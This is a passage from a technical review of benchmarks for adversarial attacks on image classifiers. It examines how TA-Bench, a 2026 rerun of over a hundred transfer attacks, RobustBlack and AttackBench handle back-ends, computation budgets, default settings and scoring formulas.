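At 16/255, RFA improves on the strong back-end by 5.6 points. Li and colleagues describe their results at this limit as consistent with those at 8/255, except that DRA overtakes RFA on the plain back-end. The results do agree on which surrogate comes first, but not on whether RFA improves on the strong back-end. On adversarially trained targets, RFA is the best attack in TA-Bench, which fits Springer and colleagues' finding that attacks made on robust surrogates transfer better to robust targets.

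RFA's original evidence did not come from a weak baseline either. Springer and colleagues designed RFA for targeted attacks and tested it with DI, TI and momentum together, using 300 iterations and a perturbation limit of 16/255. Changing only the surrogate, from a standard to a slightly robust ResNet-50, raised the targeted success rate from 40.0% to 78.8% on VGG-16 and from 3.9% to 33.4% on a vision transformer. TA-Bench's negative result is for untargeted attacks with half that perturbation limit, so it narrows the claim for RFA but doesn't contradict the original experiment.

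MoreBayesian was first tested on a plain back-end, I-FGSM, where it raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 15.6% to 73.1% in its main ImageNet comparison. It kept about a third of its gain on the strong back-end, which is therefore a much harder test. TA-Bench drew only one set of weights per iteration, so the gain did not come from extra gradients during the attack, though the fine-tuning beforehand requires computation that the standard surrogate does not need.

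### Gains that appear only on a strong back-end

TA-Bench also contains attacks that gain more on the strong back-end than on the weak one, so one can't correct for a weak baseline simply by discounting the gains. In the table below, a gain is the reduction in the targets' mean accuracy, and a negative number means that the attack did worse than the back-end alone.

| Attack | Surrogate | Gain on plain back-end | Gain on strong back-end |
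|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | ResNet-50 | 15.23 | 3.73 |
| SGM | EfficientNetV2-M | 15.82 | 25.16 |
| SGM | Swin-B | 4.26 | 20.97 |
| SE | DeiT-B | 1.10 | 17.97 |
| SE | ViT-B | 0.13 | −3.19 |
| LinBP | ConvNeXt-B | −0.73 | 14.83 |

SGM and LinBP change how gradients flow back through the surrogate, and SE is an attack for vision transformers. On the plain back-end, SE barely improved on I-FGSM with any surrogate. With DeiT-B as the surrogate and the strong back-end, it produced the best result in the comparison, reducing the targets' accuracy to 18.61%.

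Percentage points exaggerate this growth somewhat. When an attack rarely succeeds, improving the perturbation pushes few more images over the decision boundary, whereas the same improvement near a 50% success rate affects many more. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, account for this. SE multiplied the odds of success on DeiT-B by 1.1 with the plain back-end and by 2.5 with the strong one, so its gain also grew by this measure. MoreBayesian's effect on the odds shrank from a factor of 4.2 to 1.5.

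An attack that adds nothing to I-FGSM may thus still be valuable to someone using a stronger back-end, and there is no formula for predicting the gain on one back-end from the gain on another. SE's results on DeiT-B and ViT-B show that the surrogate also matters. According to Li and colleagues, these two models have the same architecture but were trained differently.

### How fair the test is

TA-Bench gives several new attacks a clear advantage by tuning them on 500 images outside the test set. Li and colleagues chose the middle layer for NAA, FIA, LinBP and four others, and a scaling factor for SGM. They did this separately for each back-end, and the best choice often changed. On DeiT-B, NAA's layer moved from the 4th block to the 12th. The components of the back-end kept their default settings, so NAA was tuned and still failed to beat an untuned baseline. TAP, FDA, SE and PNA kept the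 settings from their original papers, so poor results for TAP and FDA are weaker evidence than the result for NAA.

Tuning and testing used different images but the same target models. A real attacker could not choose a layer by checking which one works best against the target. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 15 models not used in the tuning. NAA again failed to improve the strong back-end: the models' accuracy was 53.48% with NAA and 52.65% without it. MoreBayesian still helped, but its gain fell from 8.61 to 5.25 points.

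The back-end has its own advantage because it was the best of many combinations. The highest score in a large group usually includes some luck, which would disappear on a fresh set of images. Li and colleagues do not state which images they used for the search. But their detailed search results match the main comparison to the second decimal on all ten surrogates, which implies that they used the test images to choose the back-end.

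Picking the luckiest combination probably inflated the baseline only slightly, since the best six lie within 0.22 points of one another. That is far too little to explain RFA's loss of 7.30 points or MoreBayesian's gain of 8.61. It could change whether NAA scores above or below the baseline, which is another reason to call that result a tie.

A larger imbalance is that the search chose the combination that works best without any new attack, and every new attack then had to use that combination. NAA might do better with fewer transformations, or with SI in place of patch dropping. A symmetrical test would repeat the search with NAA included and compare the best attack with NAA to the best one without it. This would take far more computation, since each combination needs a run on every surrogate.

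Using the same back-end for every surrogate also makes the test harder on some surrogates than on others. Adding SI to the strong back-end weakened it on average, but with EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, it lowered the targets' accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00%. Against that stronger baseline, SGM's gain on EfficientNetV2-M would be 16 points instead of 25. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding SI raised the targets' accuracy from 35.70% to 42.92%, so the back-end without SI is the right baseline there.

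Finally, Li and colleagues were testing some of their own methods. They created MoreBayesian, which they recommend as the most consistent of the four surrogate methods. Members of the team had also created LinBP and ILA++, but neither improved on the strong back-end with the 15 further targets. Adding LinBP gave an average of 64.06%, more than 11 points worse than the back-end alone, and adding ILA++ made little difference. The team's code and image list are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

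### Testing techniques alone or in combination

Zhao et al. and Li et al. drew nearly opposite lessons from the same literature. Zhao et al. object to stacked comparisons and strip each attack down to its core technique. Li et al. argue against testing techniques in isolation and say that input augmentations and optimisers are better judged together. They point to the rest of computer vision, where researchers who propose a new network architecture train it with the best available combination of optimiser, data augmentation and regularisation. An architecture that wins only when all the networks are badly trained would not be impressive.

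Comparing two techniques in isolation shows which is more effective on its own, which helps researchers understand why attacks transfer. Testing a technique on a strong back-end shows whether it improves on existing attacks. The second test matters more to someone testing a model's defences, because they want the strongest attack they can build and have no reason to leave out DI.

Each design can mislead anyone who uses it for the other purpose. A tester who used only the plain back-end would discard SE, which turned out to be half of the strongest attack in TA-Bench, and would adopt RFA, which made the strong attack worse at 8/255. Testing on the strong back-end can't show why NAA adds nothing. NAA may have the same effect as the input transformations, or it may have a useful effect that they interfere with. Removing the transformations one at a time while keeping NAA would help distinguish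 these two explanations.

As with any stacked gain, the result of testing an attack on a strong back-end also depends on which techniques were added first. NAA had to improve on four transformations and PI together, whereas DI and TI only had to be useful enough to include in the combination. Testing on a strong back-end does rule out the possibility that a few standard techniques would have produced the same gain with no extra overhead.

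Generators that produce a perturbation in a single pass have no loop where DI or momentum could be added, so Li and colleagues could only compare them directly with the strong back-end, using ResNet-152 as the surrogate for both. The best generator, GAPF, left the targets with a mean accuracy of 52.91%, compared with 31.14% for the back-end. GAPF was slightly stronger on VGG-19 but far weaker on vision transformers. Once trained, it also needs only one pass per image, an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure.

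Later work has only partly adopted the idea of a strong back-end. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a broader benchmark, lists the more advanced back-end among TA-Bench's contributions and lets users build composite attacks from its components. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) both compare their attack DRAP with 23 earlier attacks and combine it with earlier methods. However, Wang and colleagues used plain MI-FGSM as the default back-end in their 2026 rerun and excluded combinations of techniques from different categories.

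*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) adds its new attack, ResPA, separately to DI, TI, SI, Admix and the frequency-based attack SSA. Five pairings are better evidence than one, but they do not show what ResPA would add to several of these techniques at once. NAA improved on momentum alone and on momentum with two input techniques, but later failed to improve on the five input techniques in TA-Bench.

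## More than a hundred attacks rerun under common settings

Li and colleagues tested 16 attacks on a strong back-end. In their 2026 rerun, Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred, most of them on plain MI-FGSM. Many newer attacks did worse than older ones of the same type, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers. But their settings are only partly equal, because every untargeted attack gets ten iterations while some compute about 20 times as many gradients per iteration as others.

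### Newer attacks that trail older ones

The test set contains 1,000 ImageNet images, shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. The perturbation limit is 16/255, the step size is 1.6/255, and the usual surrogate is a ResNet-50. Eight of the thirteen models are standard classifiers: the surrogate, three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers. The other five are defences. One is an adversarially trained model, and another, randomized smoothing, classifies noisy versions of the image. The remaining three (HGD, NRP and DiffPure) are designed to remove the perturbation before the image is classified.

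These are the best untargeted attacks in the rerun's six categories:

| What the attack changes | Best attack | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient calculation or update rule | MEF | 77.5% |
| Input | OPS | 91.2% |
| Loss | BFA | 71.6% |
| Surrogate | DRA | 86.4% |
| Number of surrogates | MoreBayesian | 74.1% |
| Uses a generator instead of a loop | LTP | 75.1% |

VT with momentum, which the rerun lists as VMI-FGSM, dates from 2021 and has a mean of 52.7%. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after it in the same category have lower means. Wang and colleagues single out AI-FGTM (2022), with a mean of 36.3%, and AdaMSI-FGM (2024), with a mean of 39.9%.

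Both of these attacks replace the sign function, which MI-FGSM uses to move every pixel value by a full step, however small its accumulated gradient is. AI-FGTM divides a running total of the gradients by the square root of a running total of the squared gradients, multiplies the ratio by a constant and applies the tanh function. A scaled ratio of 0.1 moves the pixel value by about a tenth of a step, while a scaled ratio of 3 moves it by almost a full step. The smaller changes also make the attack harder to see, which is the second aim of the original paper, *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable*, but success rates don't measure this.

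The input attacks follow a similar pattern. DI, from 2018, has a mean of 49.6%, while DEM, a 2020 variant that averages gradients over several copies of the image resized by different factors, has a mean of 68.1%. Of the 15 input attacks listed after DEM, seven have lower means than DEM, including Admix at 56.6%, and one has the same mean as DEM.

### What the averages include

The published means include success rates on the surrogate model, which DI fools 98.7% of the time. DI's mean transfer success rate on the other twelve models is 45.6%, four points below the published figure.

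Leaving out the surrogate lowers most means by similar amounts and rarely changes their order. It matters more for attacks that use several surrogates. The basic ensemble attack in the rerun uses four of the thirteen models as surrogates, and its published mean of 66.8% includes all four. Its mean is 52.2% on the nine models that no ensemble attack used as a surrogate.

This changes at least one ranking. CWA, an attack that targets weaknesses shared by its surrogates, has a higher published mean than LGV (59.7% against 58.8%). On the nine other models, LGV has the higher mean (44.4% against 43.2%). Both differences are small, but CWA's published lead comes from models it had direct access to.

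The defences affect the averages too. Every untargeted attack in the rerun succeeds at least 38% of the time on the adversarially trained model. Even I-FGSM, which fools the standard ViT only 7.5% of the time, reaches 39.7%. Most of these successes are probably images that the defended model misclassifies without any attack, so MI-FGSM's 40.6% and VT's 41.9% on this model are poor measures of how effective either attack is.

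A single average can also hide opposite results on different targets. TI and MI-FGSM have almost the same published mean (38.8% and 38.3%), but MI-FGSM scores higher on the seven standard targets (34.3% against 31.1%) and TI scores higher on the five defences (37.7% against 31.5%).

### What ten iterations cost

The table below shows how many gradients seven of the attacks compute in ten iterations. The last column leaves out the surrogate.

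| Attack | Gradient evaluations per iteration | Total over ten iterations | Published mean | Mean on the other 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM | 1 | 10 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| DI | 1 | 10 | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| VT | 21 | 210 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| DEM | one per resized copy | at least 20 | 68.1% | 65.5% |
| MEF | 20 | 200 | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | depends on two settings | 10 to 9,010 | 91.2% | 90.4% |

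Most of these counts come from other papers because the rerun refers readers to its code library for the number of copies. The runs behind the success rates may therefore have used different settings. VT's count assumes the original 20 neighbours. MEF's comes from an earlier version of its paper, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024), where the attack is called NCS and draws 20 samples in each of ten iterations. The range for OPS covers the ten-iteration settings that *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes in a comparison of computing requirements.

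VT's ranking above DI is the one most likely to change if the attacks used equal numbers of gradients. VT leads by only 3.3 points on the twelve models and uses 21 times as many gradients. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, DI gained 11 points when it used 20 copies instead of one. DEM leads DI by about 20 points. Extra copies probably account for some of that lead, but DEM also resizes by different factors, and the rerun cannot separate the two effects.

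MI-FGSM beats AI-FGTM on all twelve models with the same number of gradients, so AI-FGTM looks weak even without a comparison with VT. AdaMSI-FGM does better. It beat MI-FGSM on all seven standard targets, by 0.6 to 6.7 points, though not on the defences overall. According to its description in the rerun, it changes only the momentum and the step size, so it probably also needs one gradient per iteration. Its low rank relative to VT may therefore result from using fewer gradients, and one could fairly say that it improves on MI-FGSM with little or no extra computation.

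The top five attacks in this category (MEF, PGN, FGSRA, GRA and GAA) all average gradients from several points around the current image. No attack whose formula contains a single gradient per iteration has a mean above 44.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that using gradients from several neighbouring points is beneficial, but their tables do not show how much of each attack's success depends on the number of points.

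### MEF at nearly the same cost as VT

MEF's lead over VT is better evidence of a real improvement, because the two attacks used almost the same number of gradients if they ran with the settings in the table. MEF beat VT on all twelve models, by 27 points on average.

MEF searches for a region where the surrogate's loss is high throughout, on the theory that adversarial images from such flat regions transfer better than those from narrow peaks. In each iteration, it draws 20 random points around the current image, moves each one slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, and computes the gradient there. With a perturbation limit of 16, the random points lie within 32 of the current pixel values, and the move then changes each value by up to 2.4.

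Finding the worse spot exactly would require extra gradients. The attack saves these by reusing earlier ones. In the simplest version, the k-th point is

x′ₖ = xₖ − γ · sign(gₖ)

where xₖ is the random point, γ is the size of the second move, and gₖ is the gradient that the attack computed for the k-th point of the previous iteration. Subtracting its sign moves the point in the direction that should lower the loss. Qiu and colleagues' final version replaces gₖ with the difference between the gradients of the previous two iterations, which they found to transfer better.

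The formal objective is the mean loss of the sampled points minus λ times the standard deviation, which penalises variation in the loss. But Qiu and colleagues set λ to the step size divided by the number of iterations. With a step of 1.6/255 and ten iterations, λ is about 0.0006, so the penalty has almost no effect. In practice the attack is close to averaging gradients over noisy copies, but with wider noise than VT's and the additional move. It is therefore doubtful that the penalty explains MEF's success, though the move or the wider noise might.

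Qiu and colleagues did not hold iterations equal in their own comparison. They ran RAP, which searches for the worst nearby perturbation before each step, for 400 iterations, with ten inner steps in each iteration after the first hundred. That takes about 3,400 gradient evaluations, 17 times as many as NCS. RAP limited to ten iterations would be a very different attack. RAP's mean in the rerun is 53.6%, but the printed settings do not show whether it was exempt from the ten-iteration rule.

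### Why OPS is hard to compare

OPS first computes the gradient of the unaltered image. It then draws Nₑ random noise patterns, applies Nₚ random transformations to each noisy image and averages all the gradients. The total for T iterations is

gradient evaluations = T · (Nₚ · Nₑ + 1)

With both numbers at zero, OPS is identical to MI-FGSM and uses ten evaluations in ten iterations. With both at 30, it uses 9,010.

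Guo and colleagues tested this range with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ViT as the target. Their chart gives exact success rates for five settings, apparently the five with the most evaluations. If so, OPS reached 71.2% with 1,010 evaluations and 76.3% with 9,010, so about nine times the computation added about five points. OPS may therefore remain nearly as effective with far fewer evaluations than the maximum. But even 1,010 evaluations are about five times as many as VT or MEF uses, and a high rank with that many would not show that OPS uses each gradient better.

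OPS also combines several techniques, including SI's scaling, DI's resizing and padding, and ordinary data augmentation, and it can apply several of them in a row. With the added noise, it resembles the strong back-end in TA-Bench more than it resembles DI. Wang and colleagues exclude combinations of attacks from different categories, but they count OPS as a single input attack. Its lead of more than 40 points over DI reflects more techniques and, very probably, far more gradients.

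DRA's published mean is less than five points below OPS's, and DRA beats OPS by 70.8% to 60.9% on the adversarially trained model. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate once and then needs only an ordinary attack, which would take ten gradient evaluations per image on the MI-FGSM back-end. Over thousands of images, the fine-tuning would add little computation per image.

However, DRA's result may depend on the generous perturbation limit. *BlackboxBench* lists DRA among the attacks that generally need larger perturbations to stay strong. In TA-Bench, with a limit of 8/255, DRA did worse than a standard surrogate once Li and colleagues added the usual input techniques.

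### Default settings in other benchmarks

An attack's default settings differ between code libraries, so using the defaults is not a neutral choice. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) kept most settings at the defaults of the libraries it used. Its version of VT samples five neighbours instead of 20, so it needs 60 model calls per image instead of 210. Two rankings that both include VT at default settings can therefore be testing versions that differ by a factor of 3.5 in model calls.

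Unlike Wang and colleagues, they published the number of model calls for each attack. They also ran several attacks for two and five times as many iterations, which makes a comparison at roughly equal cost possible. The surrogate was a WideResNet-50-2, the perturbation limit was 16/255, and the targets were two ResNet-50 models, one standard and one adversarially trained:

| Attack | Iterations | Model calls | Standard target | Adversarially trained target |
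|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 10 | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 50 | 50 | 93.8% | 12.7% |
| DI | 10 | 10 | 94.6% | 12.1% |
| DI | 50 | 50 | 99.2% | 14.4% |
| VT | 10 | 60 | 94.8% | 12.7% |
| Admix | 10 | 150 | 98.3% | 14.2% |

At ten iterations each, VT and DI perform almost equally well on the standard target, although VT makes six times as many calls. DI with 50 calls beats VT with 60 calls. It also does slightly better than Admix with 150 calls on the standard target and about equally well on the other target. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, DI leads VT on the standard target even at ten iterations each, by 71.3% to 66.8%.

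MI-FGSM gains five points from the longer run here, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments it had stopped improving by the tenth iteration. One possible reason is that the surrogate and target here are closely related ResNets, so an attack that fits the surrogate more closely still works on the target. That similarity also limits how far the DI result applies, since a longer run might help less against a vision transformer. Success rates this close to 100% also leave little room for the attacks to differ.

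Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the target's prediction, so errors on clean images do not inflate their success rates. That may be the main reason MI-FGSM has a success rate of 10.5% on their adversarially trained model and 40.6% on the one in Wang and colleagues' rerun, although the two models may also differ in robustness.

Default settings can also weaken an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, NAA beat MI-FGSM by 43.6 points on ordinary targets. In the rerun, its lead on the seven standard targets was only 6.2 points, and it fooled the surrogate 84.7% of the time. The original tests used Inception v3 as the surrogate and the rerun used ResNet-50, so NAA had to attack a different intermediate layer. A poorly chosen layer could explain the weak result, since the best layer often changed when Li and colleagues tuned this setting.

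Differences in code can also make comparisons unfair. BlackboxBench reduces these differences by building 30 transfer attacks from a common set of blocks for transforming the input, computing the gradient, choosing the direction and updating the image. This makes the implementations more comparable, but does not by itself give the attacks equal numbers of copies.

The choice of attacks also limits the conclusions a benchmark can support. BlackboxBench, which covers attacks only up to 2023, ranks SIA as the best untargeted transfer attack; SIA applies a different transformation to each block of the image. In Wang and colleagues' rerun, SIA comes sixth among the input attacks, with a mean of 71.1%. Four of the five attacks ahead of it date from 2024 or later.

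### Which attacks count as similar

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing how well attacks from different categories work together. They argue that directly comparing attacks from different categories may mislead, because an attacker can combine them. They criticise several papers on input attacks for using gradient-based attacks as baselines.

Under that rule, VT should not be ranked against DI, because the rerun puts them in different categories. Zhao and colleagues, however, class both as input augmentation, which makes DI a natural comparison for VT.

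Other attacks are just as hard to classify. Djilani and colleagues group Admix with MI-FGSM and VT as "gradient optimization", while Wang and colleagues call Admix an input attack. FoolMix blends the image with random blocks of pixels and Admix blends it with other photographs, but only FoolMix counts as gradient-based in the rerun. MIG and TAIG both use integrated gradients, but MIG counts as gradient-based and TAIG as a change to the loss.

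These labels influence which experiments researchers run. Qiu and colleagues call VT a gradient stabilisation attack and chose eight attacks of that kind as the main baselines for NCS. They also tested NCS in combination with DI, TI, SI and Admix. These choices are reasonable under their categories, but a reader who accepts Zhao and colleagues' categories will also want to see NCS compared with DI with 20 copies.

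Wang and colleagues' argument has some merit for DI and VT. An attacker doesn't need to choose between them, because each of VT's noisy copies can be resized without computing any more gradients. But many attacks within a category can also be combined. DI can be combined with SI, for example, and the rerun still ranks one against the other. Comparing two techniques can therefore be useful even when they can be combined. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know which kind of copy works best, and answering that requires comparing VT with DI.

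Comparing attacks only within categories can also separate those with equal budgets and group those with different budgets. AI-FGTM and DI each use ten gradient evaluations, and DI's mean is 13 points higher, but they appear in different tables in the rerun. AI-FGTM is instead compared with VT, which uses 21 times as many gradient evaluations.

### Costs, model weights and saved images

Wang and colleagues ask that future papers report and analyse how much computation their attacks use, because many recent attacks become stronger by averaging over more copies. Their own tables contain only success rates. Guo and colleagues' chart is closer to what they ask for, since it plots the success rates of about 20 attacks against running time and shows peak memory use.

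Running time is also an imperfect measure because it partly depends on an attack's implementation. In that chart, Admix and two other attacks could process only one image at a time, while the experiments normally used batches of 32. Counting gradient evaluations avoids this problem but doesn't capture differences in memory use or in how well an attack runs in parallel.

The second recommendation from Wang and colleagues is to use the newest model weights, which the software library torchvision selects with the setting "DEFAULT". Torchvision has updated its ResNet models with weights trained on more strongly augmented data, and these are harder to attack. Two papers can therefore both report attacks on "ResNet-50" but use models of different robustness. Because the default can change with the next update, a paper should also record the exact version.

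Their last recommendation is to save the perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing them. Pixel values can be fractional during an attack, but the files store whole numbers. For example, a value that starts at 100 and rises by four steps of 1.6 ends at 106.4 but is saved as 106. This rounding can weaken attacks that rely on very small changes, and an attacker who has to upload a file cannot avoid it.

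Wang and colleagues accept images saved as either PNG or JPG. PNG keeps the rounded pixel values exactly, but JPG compression can weaken the perturbation or push some pixel values beyond the perturbation limit. The attacks in a comparison should therefore all use the same format and, for JPG, the same quality setting.

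## AttackBench and a fixed budget of model calls

An attacker with full access to a model can compute gradients on it directly, so they don't need a surrogate. Developers use such attacks to test their own defences. Comparisons between these attacks have the same budget problem as comparisons between transfer attacks, so Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, which limits how often each attack may run the model.

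### Why equal iterations are not enough

As with transfer attacks, the number of passes through the model per iteration varies. Restarts and searches for good settings can increase it, and so can unnecessary passes. For example, some versions of two older attacks, FAB and CW, use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two class scores separately and then subtract one from the other, although a single backward pass from the difference would be enough.

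AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 calls per image, where a call is one forward or one backward pass. This is enough for 1,000 iterations of a simple attack.

Attacks limited to the same number of iterations can make very different numbers of model calls. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, one version of FAB made 361 forward and 1,620 backward calls, while FMN made 1,000 of each, so their totals were almost equal at 1,981 and 2,000. If both had made 1,000 forward calls, each keeping its own ratio of backward to forward calls, FAB would have used about 5,500 calls and FMN 2,000.

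### How the counter works

The benchmark places the target model inside a wrapper that counts every forward and backward call. For each image, it resets the counter and computes a hash of the pixel values, which identifies the image even if a later run processes the images in a different order. It then starts the attack and stops it if the attack exceeds the call limit. It records the number of calls and the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model at any point in the run.

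Keeping the best image matters because many implementations return the last one. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 3 after 800 calls and ends with one of size 5, AttackBench records 3. The wrapper also requires no changes to the attack's code.

### Two kinds of attack on one scale

The attacks in the earlier sections all try to maximize the model's error within a perturbation limit ε. Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. FMN, for example, tightens its limit after each success and loosens it after each failure. Papers usually report a success rate for the first kind and a median perturbation size for the second, so results for the two kinds are not comparable.

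AttackBench puts both on the second scale. It runs a fixed-limit attack ten times per image with different values of ε (Cinà and colleagues, extended version). When ε limits the change to each pixel value, the search starts at 1/255. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one value that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them.

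Suppose the attack fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 but succeeds at 8/255. The six remaining runs reduce the width of the interval between failure and success from 4/255 to about 0.06/255. All ten runs share the 2,000 calls, so each gets about 100 iterations, while a smallest-perturbation attack can spend all 1,000 iterations on a single run.

### The optimality score

The smallest perturbation that an attack finds for each image determines a curve, ρ(ε), which gives the share of images that the model still classifies correctly when the attack may use perturbations up to size ε. A stronger attack makes the curve fall faster, so the area under it is smaller.

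For comparison, AttackBench constructs a "best attack" by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. The local optimality of attack a is:

local optimality = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best attack has fooled the model on every image. Aₐ and A* are the areas under the curves of the tested attack and the best attack, up to ε₀. The score is 1 if the attack matches the best result on every image. Global optimality is the average score over several models.

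In this toy example, the model classifies all eight clean images correctly, so the area under each curve equals the mean perturbation size:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Tested attack | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |

The best attack needs a perturbation of 8 for the hardest image, so the total area is 1 × 8 = 8. The score is (8 − 3.5) / (8 − 2) = 0.75.

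The example also shows a weakness in the formula. If image 8 needed a perturbation of 24 from both attacks, the means would be 4 and 5.5, and the score would rise to (24 − 5.5) / (24 − 4) = 0.925, even though the tested attack would be no better on any image. A single image that is very hard to attack can push all the scores towards 1, which makes a score of 98% on one model hard to compare with 93% on another.

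### Which attacks scored highest

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six code libraries and the original authors' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some undefended and some hardened against attack. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. They report 815 configurations in total, but the breakdown in their text (510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet) adds up to 650.

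They ranked attacks separately for four measures of perturbation size. The two highest global scores for each were:

| Measure of size | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed (ℓ0) | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | σ-zero 99.8%, FMN 87.5% |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | PDPGD 93.2%, APGD 90.9% | APGD 98.0%, PDPGD 97.3% |
| Root of the sum of squares (ℓ2) | DDN and APGD 92.9% | DDN 98.6%, APGDt 98.1% |
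| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | APGDt 97.6%, APGD 97.5% | APGDt 99.2%, PDPGD and FMN 98.2% |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and APGDt aims it at several wrong classes in turn. Both work within a fixed limit on perturbation size, so they had to divide their calls among ten runs, but they still did well. I-FGSM also came close under ℓ∞, with 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet. Most of the leading attacks normalise their gradients, and many shrink their steps as they run.

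Only σ-zero has a large lead. Members of the AttackBench team created σ-zero, DDN and FMN, so they were partly ranking their own work. A 13-point lead under the same limit on model calls is still good evidence for σ-zero, and the code is public.

The choice of models affects the closer rankings. Under ℓ2, the ALMA attack beat DDN on the undefended CIFAR-10 model (98.9% against 98.0%) and on a strong adversarially trained one (98.4% against 96.6%). But it scored 37.6% on a model whose design hides useful gradients, where DDN scored 83.2%. Over all five models, ALMA averaged 76.0% and DDN 92.9%. A tester who doesn't expect hidden gradients might prefer ALMA, despite its lower rank.

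### The same attack in different libraries

Implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART defaults to five random restarts, while the original uses one. Five full restarts of 200 calls each would use 1,000 calls, so only two of the ten runs would fit within the limit. The attack therefore ran out of calls before it could try smaller perturbations.

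On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues point to the loss function as the reason. The original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses a loss based on the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score. The loss may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions scored similarly on the undefended CIFAR-10 model, at 97.9% and 96.8% under ℓ2. Their table of leading attacks also groups the two versions as similar on ImageNet under ℓ2, which contradicts the 60-point gap reported in the text.

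The extended version lists five programming errors:

- The original code for an attack called BB crashes if its starting points do not all fool the model.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library crashes if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes under ℓ1 because the code has no case for that measure.
- ART's version of JSMA has no untargeted mode (a missing feature more than an error).
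- FMN in the Foolbox library crashes under ℓ0 when it projects the perturbation back into the allowed range.

The detailed results contain a failure that is harder to notice than a crash. Under ℓ2, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward call and no backward calls on each CIFAR-10 model, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, presumably the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack.

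By the formula, an attack that changes nothing scores zero, but its score in the table is 66.2% on that model and averages 63.0% over the five models. Foolbox's DeepFool averages only 40.6%, although it fooled the models on 98.6% of images. The published scores evidently don't follow the formula when an attack fails, so a middling score is meaningful only alongside the success rate. This problem hardly affects the leading attacks in the table above, which all fooled the models on at least 98.7% of images.

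### Forward and backward passes

Counting forward and backward passes equally is fair only if they take about the same time. The published running times allow a rough check. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model where ALMA did well, FMN made 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward calls in 277 seconds, and FAB made 360 forward and 1,618 backward calls in 288 seconds. Assuming the passes account for all of the running time, a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward pass. The same calculation for the undefended model gives nearly equal times, so counting the passes equally works well for these two models.

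Running time depends much more on the code than the number of calls does. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's I-FGSM took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282, although they made almost the same number of calls. Only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own perturbation limit, which the search for the smallest ε requires.

### Default settings

Cinà and colleagues ran nearly all attacks with their default settings to avoid introducing mistakes of their own. They made an exception for CW because most versions run 10,000 steps and repeat the run several times to find a good weight for one term of the loss. They shortened the search to fit within 2,000 calls in total.

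Shortening an attack's schedule is better than cutting the attack off partway. If an attack is set to run for 10,000 steps and reduces its step size along a cosine curve, the step size after 1,000 steps is still 98% of its starting value, so the attack has hardly begun to refine its result. But a shortened CW differs from the version that was originally tuned. Its score measures how well it works with 2,000 calls, and it might rank higher with 20,000.

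The 26% score for the ART version of APGD also reflects a default setting that suits AttackBench's limit on model calls badly, rather than a fault in the attack. The default of five restarts is sensible for someone with plenty of computing power and a single ε to test.

Some attacks also stop far below the limit. On ImageNet under ℓ1, EAD scored 90.7% with 609 calls, while APGD scored 98.0% with 1,366. AttackBench reports the number of calls next to each score but ranks attacks by score alone, so the ranking can't show which of the two would do better if both had 600 calls.

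### How the reference affects the ranking

None of the individual attacks has a global score of 100%, so the "best attack", which combines them, finds smaller perturbations than any one of them. It can only include perturbations that those attacks find, so the true smallest perturbation may be smaller still. The gap is probably widest for the model that hides its gradients, because all 20 attacks rely on gradients and that model is known to be weak against attacks that do not.

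When a better attack joins the benchmark, A* falls and the scores of the older attacks fall with it. In the toy example, lowering the best area from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the score from 0.75 to 0.69. On a single model this doesn't change the order of the older attacks as long as ε₀ stays the same, because they all share one denominator. The order of their averages can still change if the new attack is much better on one model than on another:

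| | Model 1 | Model 2, before | Model 2, after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
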